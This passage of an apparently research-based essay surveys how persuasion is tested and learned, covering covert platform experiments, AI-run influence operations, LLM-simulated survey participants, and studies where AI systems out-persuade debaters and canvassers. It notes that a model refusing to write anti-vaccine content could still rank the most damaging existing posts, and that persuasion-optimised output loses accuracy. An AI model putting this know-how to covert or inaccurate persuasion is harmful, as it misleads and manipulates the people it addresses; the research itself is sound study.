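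A platform's tests of its own pages don't appear in these archives. The Digital Services Act lets regulators ask the largest platforms to explain how they test their algorithms, so a European regulator could investigate an experiment like LinkedIn's, but it would need some reason to ask. Independent researchers might supply one, but the *Annual Report* (2026) of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media describes increasing barriers to getting the data such researchers need.

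### What takedowns reveal

Platforms and AI companies also publish reports on covert influence operations they have shut down. *OpenAI Revealed* (Ginzburg, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a pro-Russian operation that used ChatGPT. It centred on a fake research institute, supposedly Israeli, that published copied articles and claimed links to figures such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI blocked the accounts behind the operation.

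An outsider who uses a commercial chatbot has one more company to hide from. An AI company such as OpenAI can act against an operation even if the material appears on somebody else's website, but only if the operation uses the company's own services. False claims create another risk. The details that make a fake institute look respectable, such as a famous professor on its staff, are also the easiest to check, because anyone can ask the professor whether he works there.

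Some recent operations have been much larger. Edelson (2026), in *Particularly Disturbing and Dangerous*, also for ynet, relays a New York Times report that Iran and China run fully autonomous AI influence campaigns, and that a Tel Aviv company used AI agents to take over a thousand accounts that joined online discussion of an election. Sarwar (2026), in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, reports on automated interference in a public consultation about policies such as banning disposable vapes. Researchers called it the first documented large-scale case in a formal public health consultation.

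These cases show that people notice some covert persuasion. They are weaker evidence about whether people notice experiments, because an operation can post thousands of messages without comparing them or learning anything. An operator who watches which messages spread could be learning by trial and error, but the accounts would look much the same to an outsider either way.

### Do failed trials give the experimenter away?

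Trial and error takes many attempts, and each one carries some risk of discovery. If each trial has a 1% chance of exposing the whole project, the chance of getting through 100 trials unnoticed is about 37%, and for 500 trials it is under 1%. Exposure can bring complaints, bans and legal threats, and the experimenter can also lose the audience. After the Reddit experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

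This argument is sound if the risk is 1%, but for most commercial tests it must be far lower. Most of the thousands of ideas that Bing tests each year fail, yet users see only a slightly different page. People also have no reason to report an advertisement for being dull. If somebody does complain, it will usually be about one message, and perhaps nobody will connect that message with the others.

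A failed attempt at persuasion is probably more likely to raise an alarm when the request is large, strange or illegal. A bank clerk who refuses a stranger's request to move a customer's money has good reason to tell a manager. The con men who paid police and consoled their victims were guarding against such reports. A persuader can practise small, ordinary requests in near secrecy, because someone who decides against a brand of toothpaste has nothing to report.

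Persuasion may be much weaker when the persuader hides the attempt to persuade, and not only the experiment. Facebook's message openly asked people to vote, and hiding the experiment did not weaken it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

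The stealthy chatbot's effect may have been smaller partly because the subject seldom came up, so its users may have heard less argument. Smaller effects take more people to detect. By the usual rule for sample sizes, detecting the open conversation's effect takes about 120 people per group, while detecting the stealthy chatbot's takes about 13,800. A persuader who hides the persuasion would need over 100 times as many people to find out whether it works, and still more to find out which version works best.

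### The cases nobody knows about

The known cases are a biased sample. The four experiments in the table became public because researchers wanted to publish them or had planned to disclose them, but a swindler or an advertiser has no such wish. Takedown reports cover only operations that somebody caught. An experimenter who keeps quiet and never gets caught leaves no public record, so nobody can tell from the known cases how often secrecy succeeds.

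Comparing lists from different investigators would help a little in estimating how many operations go unnoticed. Suppose a platform and an AI company each uncover 20 operations, and ten appear on both lists. If the two searched independently, each probably finds about half of what exists, which suggests a total of about 40, with about ten undiscovered. But operations that are hard for one company to find are probably hard for the other too, so the true total is likely to be higher. Tests that a platform quietly runs on its own users would not be on either list.

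## Whether anyone can predict what will persuade without testing it

A persuader who could predict which message would work would not need to spend money and time on experiments, or hide them. Political consultants are paid partly because they claim this skill, and some firms now offer language models that imitate voters or customers to predict their responses. Researchers can check both the consultants and the models by comparing their predictions with the results of real experiments.

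### Political professionals

For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues collected 172 short written messages that people in politics had used for or against 21 policies. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* quotes two of these messages, both about legalising marijuana. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that legalisation would increase demand and crime. The Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legalisation, argued that the resources spent on arrests could go to testing rape kits or helping at-risk teenagers.

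To measure each message's effect, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none. They then asked everyone for their opinions, collecting 67,215 answers. Next, 1,524 political practitioners made 22,763 forecasts of the messages' effects, and 21,247 members of the public made 63,442. The researchers scored the forecasts by how well they matched the measured effects.

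Both the practitioners and the public did barely better than chance. Of the practitioners, 65% had worked in politics for over a decade and 91% had helped to develop messages, but neither experience nor expertise on the issue made their forecasts noticeably better. The public overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reports from an interview with Broockman that the practitioners also disagreed with one another, so they were not all following the same mistaken theory.

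Measurement error probably explains some of the low score. The survey collected fewer than 400 answers per message, so on a yes-or-no question luck would typically move a message's measured effect by 2.5 points or more, before any statistical adjustment. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, someone who knew them all would still pick the higher-scoring of two messages only about 71% of the time. That is well above chance, so a large advantage for the practitioners should still have been visible. In Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), Kalla advises testing messages in surveys instead of relying on gut feeling.

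### Experts on other experiments

Behavioural scientists had a similar failure with a megastudy, a large field experiment that compares many interventions on the same outcome. According to the review *Megastudies*, 30 scientists from 15 American universities worked in small teams to design 54 ways of encouraging exercise, and tried them on 61,293 people. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) reports that 45% of the interventions significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% had an effect that was still measurable after the four-week interventions ended. Impartial judges forecast the results but failed to predict which interventions would do best. With about 1,100 people per intervention, the measured ranking must have been partly luck.

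Other experts have done much better. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked 119 of them to forecast a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Their average forecasts correlated at 0.87 with the actual effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, found that 127 economists predicted the results of an education-policy experiment far more accurately than 6,200 German households did. *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a study closer to persuasion, had 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. Academics and practitioners forecast more accurately than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects.

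Part of the difference may be that experts know effects are usually small. This makes their forecasts more accurate but doesn't help them choose between two messages, and it is the one advantage that Broockman and colleagues removed from their comparison. Averaging also matters. If 100 forecasters each have a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth, and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a correlation of about 0.9. Real forecasters share many errors, so averaging helps them less than this. But a crowd of experts can still do well when hardly any member does, and a campaign that hires only one consultant misses this benefit.

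### Why experience teaches so little

Someone who has written political messages for ten years has had a lot of practice, but whether practice produces skill depends on the setting, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent decades documenting the errors of professional judgement. They expected to disagree but agreed on most points.

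Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions. The setting must contain regularities that a person could learn, and the person must have had long practice, with quick and unambiguous feedback, in which to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the feedback condition similarly, citing the psychologist Robin Hogarth among others. Nurses in a ward for newborn babies met both conditions, and could spot dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman's early job assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army didn't meet both. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school's figures showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. They consider long-term political events and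 the future prices of individual shares effectively unpredictable.

Campaigners get particularly bad feedback, because nobody sees how people would have voted without the message. If the candidate wins, the message gets some of the credit, even if it lost the candidate votes. Campaigners also have few results to learn from, since each campaign adds only one.

But a lack of feedback cannot be the whole explanation. The staff who bet on Obama's fundraising emails and the manager at Quicken Loans had the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, in test after test, and still guessed badly. They may have lacked the other condition, which is regularities that people can learn. Theories of political advertising that fitted one election failed at the next, which suggests that few of the regularities are simple and lasting enough for anyone to learn. If what works keeps changing, or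 depends on many details of the moment, people can learn from a test what worked this time without getting much better at guessing the next result. On this view, learning faster would not be enough to solve the problem, though a mind that could keep track of more details at once might find regularities that people miss.

### Asking a model to play the audience

A language model is trained on far more text about people than any consultant has read. Researchers use such models as simulated participants, prompting them to answer or act as a particular kind of person would. In an example from Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, researchers give the model a profile of a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics, along with a banner offering free shipping on orders over $25, and ask whether this person would click. They then ask again with the same profile and a banner offering members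 20% off. They repeat this for many profiles, and the difference between the two simulated click rates is the predicted effect.

The method copies a randomised experiment, except that the model can simulate the same shopper under both conditions, with no memory of one carrying over to the other. This is impossible with real shoppers, who cannot unsee a banner. Using identical groups removes chance differences between the shoppers in each. In Hut and Masoero's simulations, this made the standard errors about 2.4 times smaller, which would otherwise have taken nearly six times as many simulated shoppers.

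The strongest evidence for the method comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how such samples would respond to each message or scenario. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation was 0.85 in the earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used a slightly different set of effects.

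The models cannot be making these predictions mainly by remembering published results. The correlations remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) takes the same precaution with a wide range of economic experiments. Its models were given only the plans that researchers had registered in advance, and the results came out after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were substantially better than predicting no effect, or predicting the average effect from other papers.

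GPT-4 did consistently overestimate the size of effects. Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes in an article on the *Nature* paper that the predicted effects were around twice the real size. He adds that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples than for others.

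Simulations of other experiments err in a similar way. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published psychology experiments on three models and reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, usually with larger effects than in the original studies. The models reproduced only 46–63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used a task in which people rate the accuracy of political headlines. It found that models could show whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not reliably how large it was or how much it varied between groups. A persuader would need to know how effects vary between groups to tailor messages to different audiences.

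Language models also make mistakes that are harder to correct than exaggeration. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) gave a model the set-ups of 276 economic field experiments and asked it to pick the true conclusion from three options. The other two were the reverse of the truth and a statement that there was no relationship. The model chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When asked repeatedly, it was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Many of the failures concerned ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Asking the model again would not reveal these mistakes, because it would nearly always give the same wrong answer.

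There is also a little evidence about groups, where persuasion often takes place. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used a model to simulate groups discussing foreign-policy decisions, some as equals and some as advisers to a leader. The simulated effects were in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time, and the experiments tested famous biases that were surely in the model's training data. Zhu and colleagues suggest using such simulations to choose which experiments to run on real groups, which seems to be about as much as six comparisons can support.

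### Amazon's simulated customers

Hut and Masoero tried the method on the 67 old marketing tests whose results would often have changed if the firm had rerun them. Each test compared two versions of the marketing on a busy shopping page and counted clicks. For each test, the researchers simulated 1,000 customers, each modelled on a real customer from that test, and showed every simulated customer both versions.

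The simulation predicted the direction of the recorded result 70% of the time, which looks unimpressive compared with the alternatives.

| Way of predicting which version won | Agreement with the recorded result |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% |
| Always saying the new version is better | 57% |
| Running the real test again | 69% |
| Simulated customers | 70% |
| Knowing every true effect (a rough estimate) | 77% |

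The last figure is the highest score anyone could expect on records this noisy, assuming that true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. The useful part of the scale therefore runs only from 57% to about 77%. With just 67 tests, the simulation's score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the low end of its range is close to the score for always predicting a positive result. The simulation also tended to predict positive results. Because most of the recorded results were positive, that tendency would raise its score even if it could not tell a good banner from a bad one. Hut and Masoero therefore see no clear evidence that the simulation carried any information about direction, though it may have carried some that these tests can't detect.

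The simulation was also a poor guide to decisions. When the researchers sorted results into launch, reject and inconclusive, the simulation matched the real tests 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. This was partly because it predicted effects several times too large, so its results were almost never inconclusive.

The researchers could correct most of the error in size by calibration, which means adjusting a model's output to fit real data. For a period before each test, when all customers saw the same page, they had the model predict each customer's activity without seeing it, then compared the predictions with the real activity. The simulated customers were too active, so the researchers fitted a curve that converts simulated activity into realistic activity, and applied it to the predictions for the test itself. On the 16 tests where they tried this, the squared error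 fell by a factor of about 77 after allowing for noise in the real results, which means the typical error became almost nine times smaller.

That is a large reduction in error, but it may not help a shop choose the better banner. If the simulation predicts that the worse banner will gain five points and calibration shrinks this to a fifth of a point, the shop will still choose the worse banner. Since most real effects were small, a forecaster who predicted no difference in every test would also have made small errors in most of them.

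### Why GPT-4 did well and the shoppers didn't

The two studies measure rather different things, though their results look contradictory. In a survey experiment, people read the message because researchers ask them to, then immediately say what they think. A language model does much the same. A shopper may scroll past a banner without looking, or may want only cat food and have no interest in other discounts. Hut and Masoero point out that a profile leaves out a customer's mood and purpose that day. Their model responded more decisively to the banners than real customers did, perhaps because it had to process banners that many customers ignored.

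The size of the effects probably matters even more. Suppose a simulator's predictions are typically one point too high or too low. If real effects have a standard deviation of three points, the simulator will predict the direction of an effect correctly about 90% of the time. If the standard deviation is a tenth of a point, it will be right about 53% of the time. Large shops and search engines mostly need to choose between versions whose effects differ very little, which is where a simulator helps least.

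A high correlation across many experiments can also mislead a persuader who needs to choose among the messages in one experiment. For example, five messages on an obscure policy might have effects from 8 to 12 points, and five about a presidential candidate might have effects from 0 to 2. A forecaster who predicts 10 for every message in the first group and 1 for every message in the second knows only that opinions on obscure policies are easier to change. These forecasts would have a correlation of about 0.97 with the true effects, but they wouldn't help anyone choose the best message in either group. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for simulated participants consists of correlations pooled across studies in this way.

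If a correlation of 0.85 held within a single set of five advertisements, the campaign could pick one by simulation and get 85% of the gain from a perfect test, without paying any respondents. It should expect less, because the correlations were lower when Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects, where the choice is between many interventions with the same aim. They were still comparable to those for the pooled forecasts of experts, who also find megastudies hard to predict.

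*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* also distinguishes imitating what people do from predicting how an intervention changes it. It tests models on two field experiments, in Ghana and Sweden, that had raised COVID-19 vaccination. Suppose 70% of people in a town get vaccinated. A model might use age, education and past behaviour to predict almost perfectly who they will be, yet fail to predict whether a reminder letter would raise the figure to 71% or 75%. Persuaders need to know the letter's effect, and a simulation that looks lifelike may not predict it.

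Someone choosing between messages needs only a correct ranking, so it doesn't matter if a simulator exaggerates the size of the effects. That makes the present simulators more useful to persuaders than to scientists, who usually want to know the size. It also makes them open to misuse. Bickley describes how the *Nature* researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media content most likely to put people off COVID-19 vaccines. A model that refuses to write such content could still help someone choose the most damaging of the existing posts, and testing them on simulated people doesn't alert platforms or draw complaints.

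### Does a simulator escape Kelly's argument?

Kelly's complaint about thinkism was that thinking cannot supply data that nobody has collected. A simulator relies instead on the enormous amount people have already written about how they and others react, and more records of that kind improve it. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models further on 2.9 million answers that 400,491 people had given in 210 experiments. On studies absent from this training, the best model's predicted answers came 36% closer to the real spread of answers. This knowledge still came from trial and error, carried out by other people. Kelly's cell biologist has no comparable archive on ageing, so persuasion is easier to work out by thinking than his examples suggest.

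He also argued that people must check any simulation against the real thing, and that the check can go no faster than the real thing does. The statisticians agree with him. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify simulated readers' responses to headlines from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of past headline tests. The raw simulation recovered only 39% of the real effect, and calibration against human results closed the gap. The simulated effects were too small in this study, but too large with GPT-4 and the simulated shoppers. So a persuader cannot apply one standard correction, such as halving every prediction, and has to test real people to learn how far off the simulator is in each kind of setting.

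According to Persson and colleagues, a calibrated simulation gives the right answer when two assumptions hold. The simulated response must capture everything about the new message that would change how people react, and it must relate to real responses in the same way as in the cases used for calibration. Testers can partly check these assumptions on old experiments, but checking them for a new kind of message requires trying it on people. The researchers call a test on a model "correct only by assumption", unlike a randomised test on people, which is correct by design.

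*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using simulated answers. A tester can check the simulator against some human results and then trust it alone, or can combine simulated answers with a human sample in each new study. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* favours supplementing human data, because replacing it is unreliable.

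The better the model predicts individual answers, the fewer participants the second approach needs. If its predictions correlate at *r* with people's real answers, and simulated answers are practically free, the number of people needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of up to *r*². A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of participants by at most 9%, and halving it takes a correlation of about 0.7. Individuals are hard to predict, so the reduction will often be small.

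Screening ideas with a simulator could save more tests. If ten of 100 ideas are good, and the simulator correctly identifies 70% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones, it passes seven good ideas and 27 bad ones. The persuader then runs 34 tests on people instead of 100, and about one in five succeeds instead of one in ten, but three good ideas are lost. In Luuk's model, this kind of saving comes from intelligence. If the Amazon simulation was no better than a guess, screening with it would have saved nothing, because it would have rejected the same share of good ideas as bad ones.

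Part of Kelly's argument therefore doesn't apply to a persuader with a good simulator, who can start from other people's experience and make fewer mistakes in public. But the persuader still needs real responses to check the simulator, and needs new ones when tastes or the news change. Persson and colleagues add that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would help most, and that slow outcomes make this worse. A shop can calibrate its simulated customers on last week's clicks, but it could also test clicks on real customers quickly and cheaply. A campaign would gain far more from simulating how people will vote after two months of hearing both sides, but it has almost no measured effects on votes to calibrate on.

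## AI systems that persuade well without practising on their audience

A simulator helps a persuader choose between messages that somebody else has written. Language models can also write the messages and hold whole conversations, and in several large experiments since 2025 they have changed people's minds more than skilled humans did. These models had not practised on the people they persuaded, and most are not known to have been trained to persuade at all. This looks like a counterexample to the view that people or machines learn influence only by failing on real people, unless those failures happened somewhere else.

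### Trials that other people have already run

People have sold, pleaded, preached and campaigned for thousands of years, and have written a lot of it down. The record includes advertisements, sermons, closing speeches and begging letters, as well as manuals, such as Hopkins's and Cialdini's, that explain what worked. Arguments on internet forums come with replies, so they also show how people reacted. A language model learns by predicting the next words of text like this. To predict how an argument for rent control continues, it has to learn what people say in favour of the policy. To predict the reply, it has to learn which points people accept and which annoy them. A newcomer who had absorbed all this could avoid many of the usual failures by learning from other people's.

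But the record mostly preserves attempts to persuade without their results. A fundraising letter doesn't show how much money it raised, and advertisers who counted coupons had little reason to publish the counts. Publishers reprint the speeches of people who won, whether or not the speeches helped them win. A model could therefore learn how attempts to persuade usually sound without learning which ones work. Reasoning alone can't settle whether this happens, so researchers have tested the models on people.

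### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison with skilled humans. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the research. They ran four randomised experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes and rated the statement again. The software randomly assigned each person a human or an AI partner and didn't tell them which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were six models from four developers.

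| Human persuaders | Number | Relevant experience | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 conversations in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Nearly nine years of competitive debating on average | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 conversations at work | 6.9 | 5.9 |

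The researchers tried to give the humans a fair chance. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy statements and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The best persuaders in each of these three expert groups won prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The best, a debater, came within four points of it.

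The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. On average, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the comparison group, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

### What practice did for the humans

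The canvassers had held hundreds of times as many persuasive conversations as the selected laypeople had in their tournament, but the two groups did about equally well. This may be because the canvassers had practised a different skill. They talk to people face to face, can see when somebody is losing interest, and usually ask for money, none of which helps much in a typed argument about government policy. But they did no better relative to the AI when they asked for money for a charity they knew, though they still had to type.

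The selected laypeople beat the random ones by 2.5 points. Practice could explain the difference, but so could picking the best people, or paying them twice as much per hour and offering bonuses. During the tournament, they found out only whether they had got through to the next round, so they had very little to learn from.

The second experiment came closest to testing practice with feedback. Hackenburg and colleagues invited back 43 of the debaters and gave them a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were only 1.0 point more persuasive. The margin of error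 runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them any more persuasive.

After coaching, the gap between debaters and AI narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, on an estimate that pools the first two experiments and puts the original gap higher than the table does. Only about half of the narrowing came from the debaters' improvement, and the rest came from the AI scoring somewhat lower the second time.

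This is weak evidence that feedback is useless, because the debaters got so little of it. Each had about 20 scored conversations. How far a person's rating moves depends on much besides the persuader, including the person's mood, prior knowledge and care in answering. If these things make the change vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, then by the usual rule for sample sizes, a debater would need 16 × (20/2)², or 1,600, conversations with each of two styles of argument to detect a two-point difference between them. A debater with 20 conversations has too few to tell whether a personal story worked well, much like the swindler who has made ten attempts.

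The canvassers had enough conversations to learn from, but they hadn't chosen their approach at random or kept a comparison group. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much a human would gain from large amounts of good feedback. They provide even less about an AI, because none of them compared the same AI with and without feedback from its audience.

### Skill or volume

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and began its reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. This eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, leaving an estimated difference of zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

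Slowing the AI down also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of humans and AI systems, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number. The researchers did not vary the number of claims independently, so they can't be sure that the claims themselves persuaded people. A long message full of facts might instead persuade by making its writer look knowledgeable.

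If the AI led because it wrote more, its lead is not evidence of unusual insight into people. A debater who could type several hundred words a second might have done as well. The tie matters more to the question of whether a newcomer can persuade without practice. Message for message, an AI with no known practice in these debates was as persuasive as people who had spent years arguing in competitions and had then studied its methods.

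An experiment by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), reported in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, suggests how a model can manage this. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target knows only some of the facts and would choose a different proposal after learning all of them, so the persuader wins by revealing the right facts and withholding others. The persuader can sometimes see what the target knows and wants, and otherwise has to ask.

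When the target was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts, and the persuader had to ask questions to learn which facts mattered, OpenAI's o3 model won 6% of the games and humans won 29%. The model mostly listed facts without finding out which ones mattered. With human targets it asked even fewer questions, yet it won 51% of the games, while human persuaders won 34%. Each side played only about 44 games, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the model's improvement from 6% to 51% is far too large to be explained that way. Human targets volunteered information and tolerated long lists of facts, and some were willing to do the persuader a favour when they lost nothing by it.

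Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have been reusing familiar arguments associated with the topic. This is what we would expect if the argument from recorded experience is right. Arguments that have appealed to many people will probably appeal to the next person too, but they are less useful when success depends on something the record doesn't contain, such as what a particular target knows.

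### The trials behind the instructions

The AI beat the debaters without practising on its audience, but the researchers had, in a sense, practised for it. They told it to rely on information because earlier experiments had found that this instruction worked best.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. For each conversation, the software randomly picked one of eight strategies, most of them from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the other person's moral values. Models had an average effect of 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible.

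Two of the recommended strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than this minimal instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing is a style of sympathetic conversation that has worked door to door. Someone choosing a strategy from the published research could easily have picked one of these. This supports Kelly so far, because it took an experiment to show that they did worse.

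But the tested instruction added only about 2.3 points, and the AI's smallest lead over an uncoached human group was 4.6 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that the AI would have won without the instruction. A later study casts doubt on even the 2.3-point gain. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models either the same kind of information instruction or a plain request to persuade. Across two survey experiments with 19,145 people, the information instruction was no more effective overall than the plain request.

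The average does not show how much the models differed. With the information instruction, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 20.3% of people to its side of the issue, compared with 17.4% without it. OpenAI's GPT-5 moved only 11.0% with the instruction and 20.4% without it. A campaign that applied the 2025 findings to GPT-5 would have lost nearly half of the effect. Experimental findings about one model can evidently stop holding when the model changes, much as lessons from one election did at the next.

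Without being told to, GPT-5 often suggested actions such as signing a petition or calling a representative. People changed their views more in conversations with more of these suggestions, but not in conversations with more sources and numbers. These are only correlations, since a model may suggest a petition to someone who already seems convinced. Still, they fit badly with the idea that people are persuaded mainly by facts. They also suggest that GPT-5 had picked up a useful method of persuasion on its own.

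Chen and colleagues also compared the models with real political advertising. On tuition fees for illegal immigrants, a campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3 points on average. The AI had more time, since the video lasted a minute at most and the conversation ran to about seven turns. An earlier study with an older model found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

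The donation experiment relied on earlier trials. The AI competing with the canvassers was told to explain what a gift would achieve, a strategy that came from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's two experiments, with 14,779 people, AI increased the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but its effects on people's opinions did not correlate with its effects on their actions. Evidence about changing opinions would therefore have been a poor guide to raising money, so the researchers needed new trials to choose the donation strategy.

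### Training on measured persuasion

The 2025 experiments also come closest to showing what an AI gains from practice. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far the person's opinion moved. At an average of nine minutes each, these conversations had taken more than 8,000 hours of people's time. The scoring model predicted how persuasive a reply would be at a given point in a conversation. For each reply, the persuading model wrote at least 12 versions, and the scoring model picked the one to send. Meta's system for writing advertisements learned from past clicks in a similar way.

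On open models with only basic training in conversation, this added 2.3 points. One small model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model that was more expensive to run. On the leading commercial models of the time, the gain averaged only 0.6 points, on top of an effect of around ten points. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so choosing among them makes less difference, as with advertisements in a presidential race.

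The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this gave no clear improvement. This may be because some of those conversations succeeded only because the listener was ready to change their mind, so the models were copying luck as well as skill. The scoring model had an advantage here because it also learned from conversations that failed.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the trials contributed. A model with the minimal instruction had an effect of 8.3 points. The information instruction raised this to 10.6, and the scoring model would bring a leading model to about 11.2. Roughly three-quarters of the effect was therefore present before anyone used results from a persuasion experiment to improve it. The figures come from different mixtures of models, so the true share could easily be somewhat higher or lower, but it is surely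 large.

It is harder to say what produced that three-quarters. Some of it came from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one set of open models identically for conversation, so the models differed mainly in how much computing had gone into learning from text. Each tenfold increase in this computing added about 1.8 points of persuasion. None of these models had practised persuading anyone, so this is probably the best evidence that a model can learn persuasion from text.

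The rest of a commercial model's training may include a kind of practice. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies, then train it to write replies that rate highly. The ratings teach the model what an audience likes, though they aren't feedback on persuasion, so the model has learned from more than existing text. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points, about twice the gain from a tenfold increase in computing. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to know what caused the difference.

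Using the scoring model to select for persuasion also lowered the share of accurate claims in the open models' messages by about two percentage points. Information instructions lowered accuracy more, from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o. A persuader who measures only changes of opinion has no reason to notice these inaccuracies, at least until the audience notices them.

A model could in principle practise on machines instead of people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built training environments from records of people persuading one another, where small models improved considerably. Whether such gains carry over to humans depends on how closely the simulated listeners resemble people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) finds that simulated participants made only by prompting a language model don't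 change their minds the way people do.

Records of real conversations would be more useful. The UK AI Security Institute has refused to release most of the transcripts from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. It is concerned about personal data, and also that transcripts marked with how far each person was persuaded could help somebody train a more persuasive model. So the institute thinks measured results would add to what models have already learned.

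### When the audience does the learning

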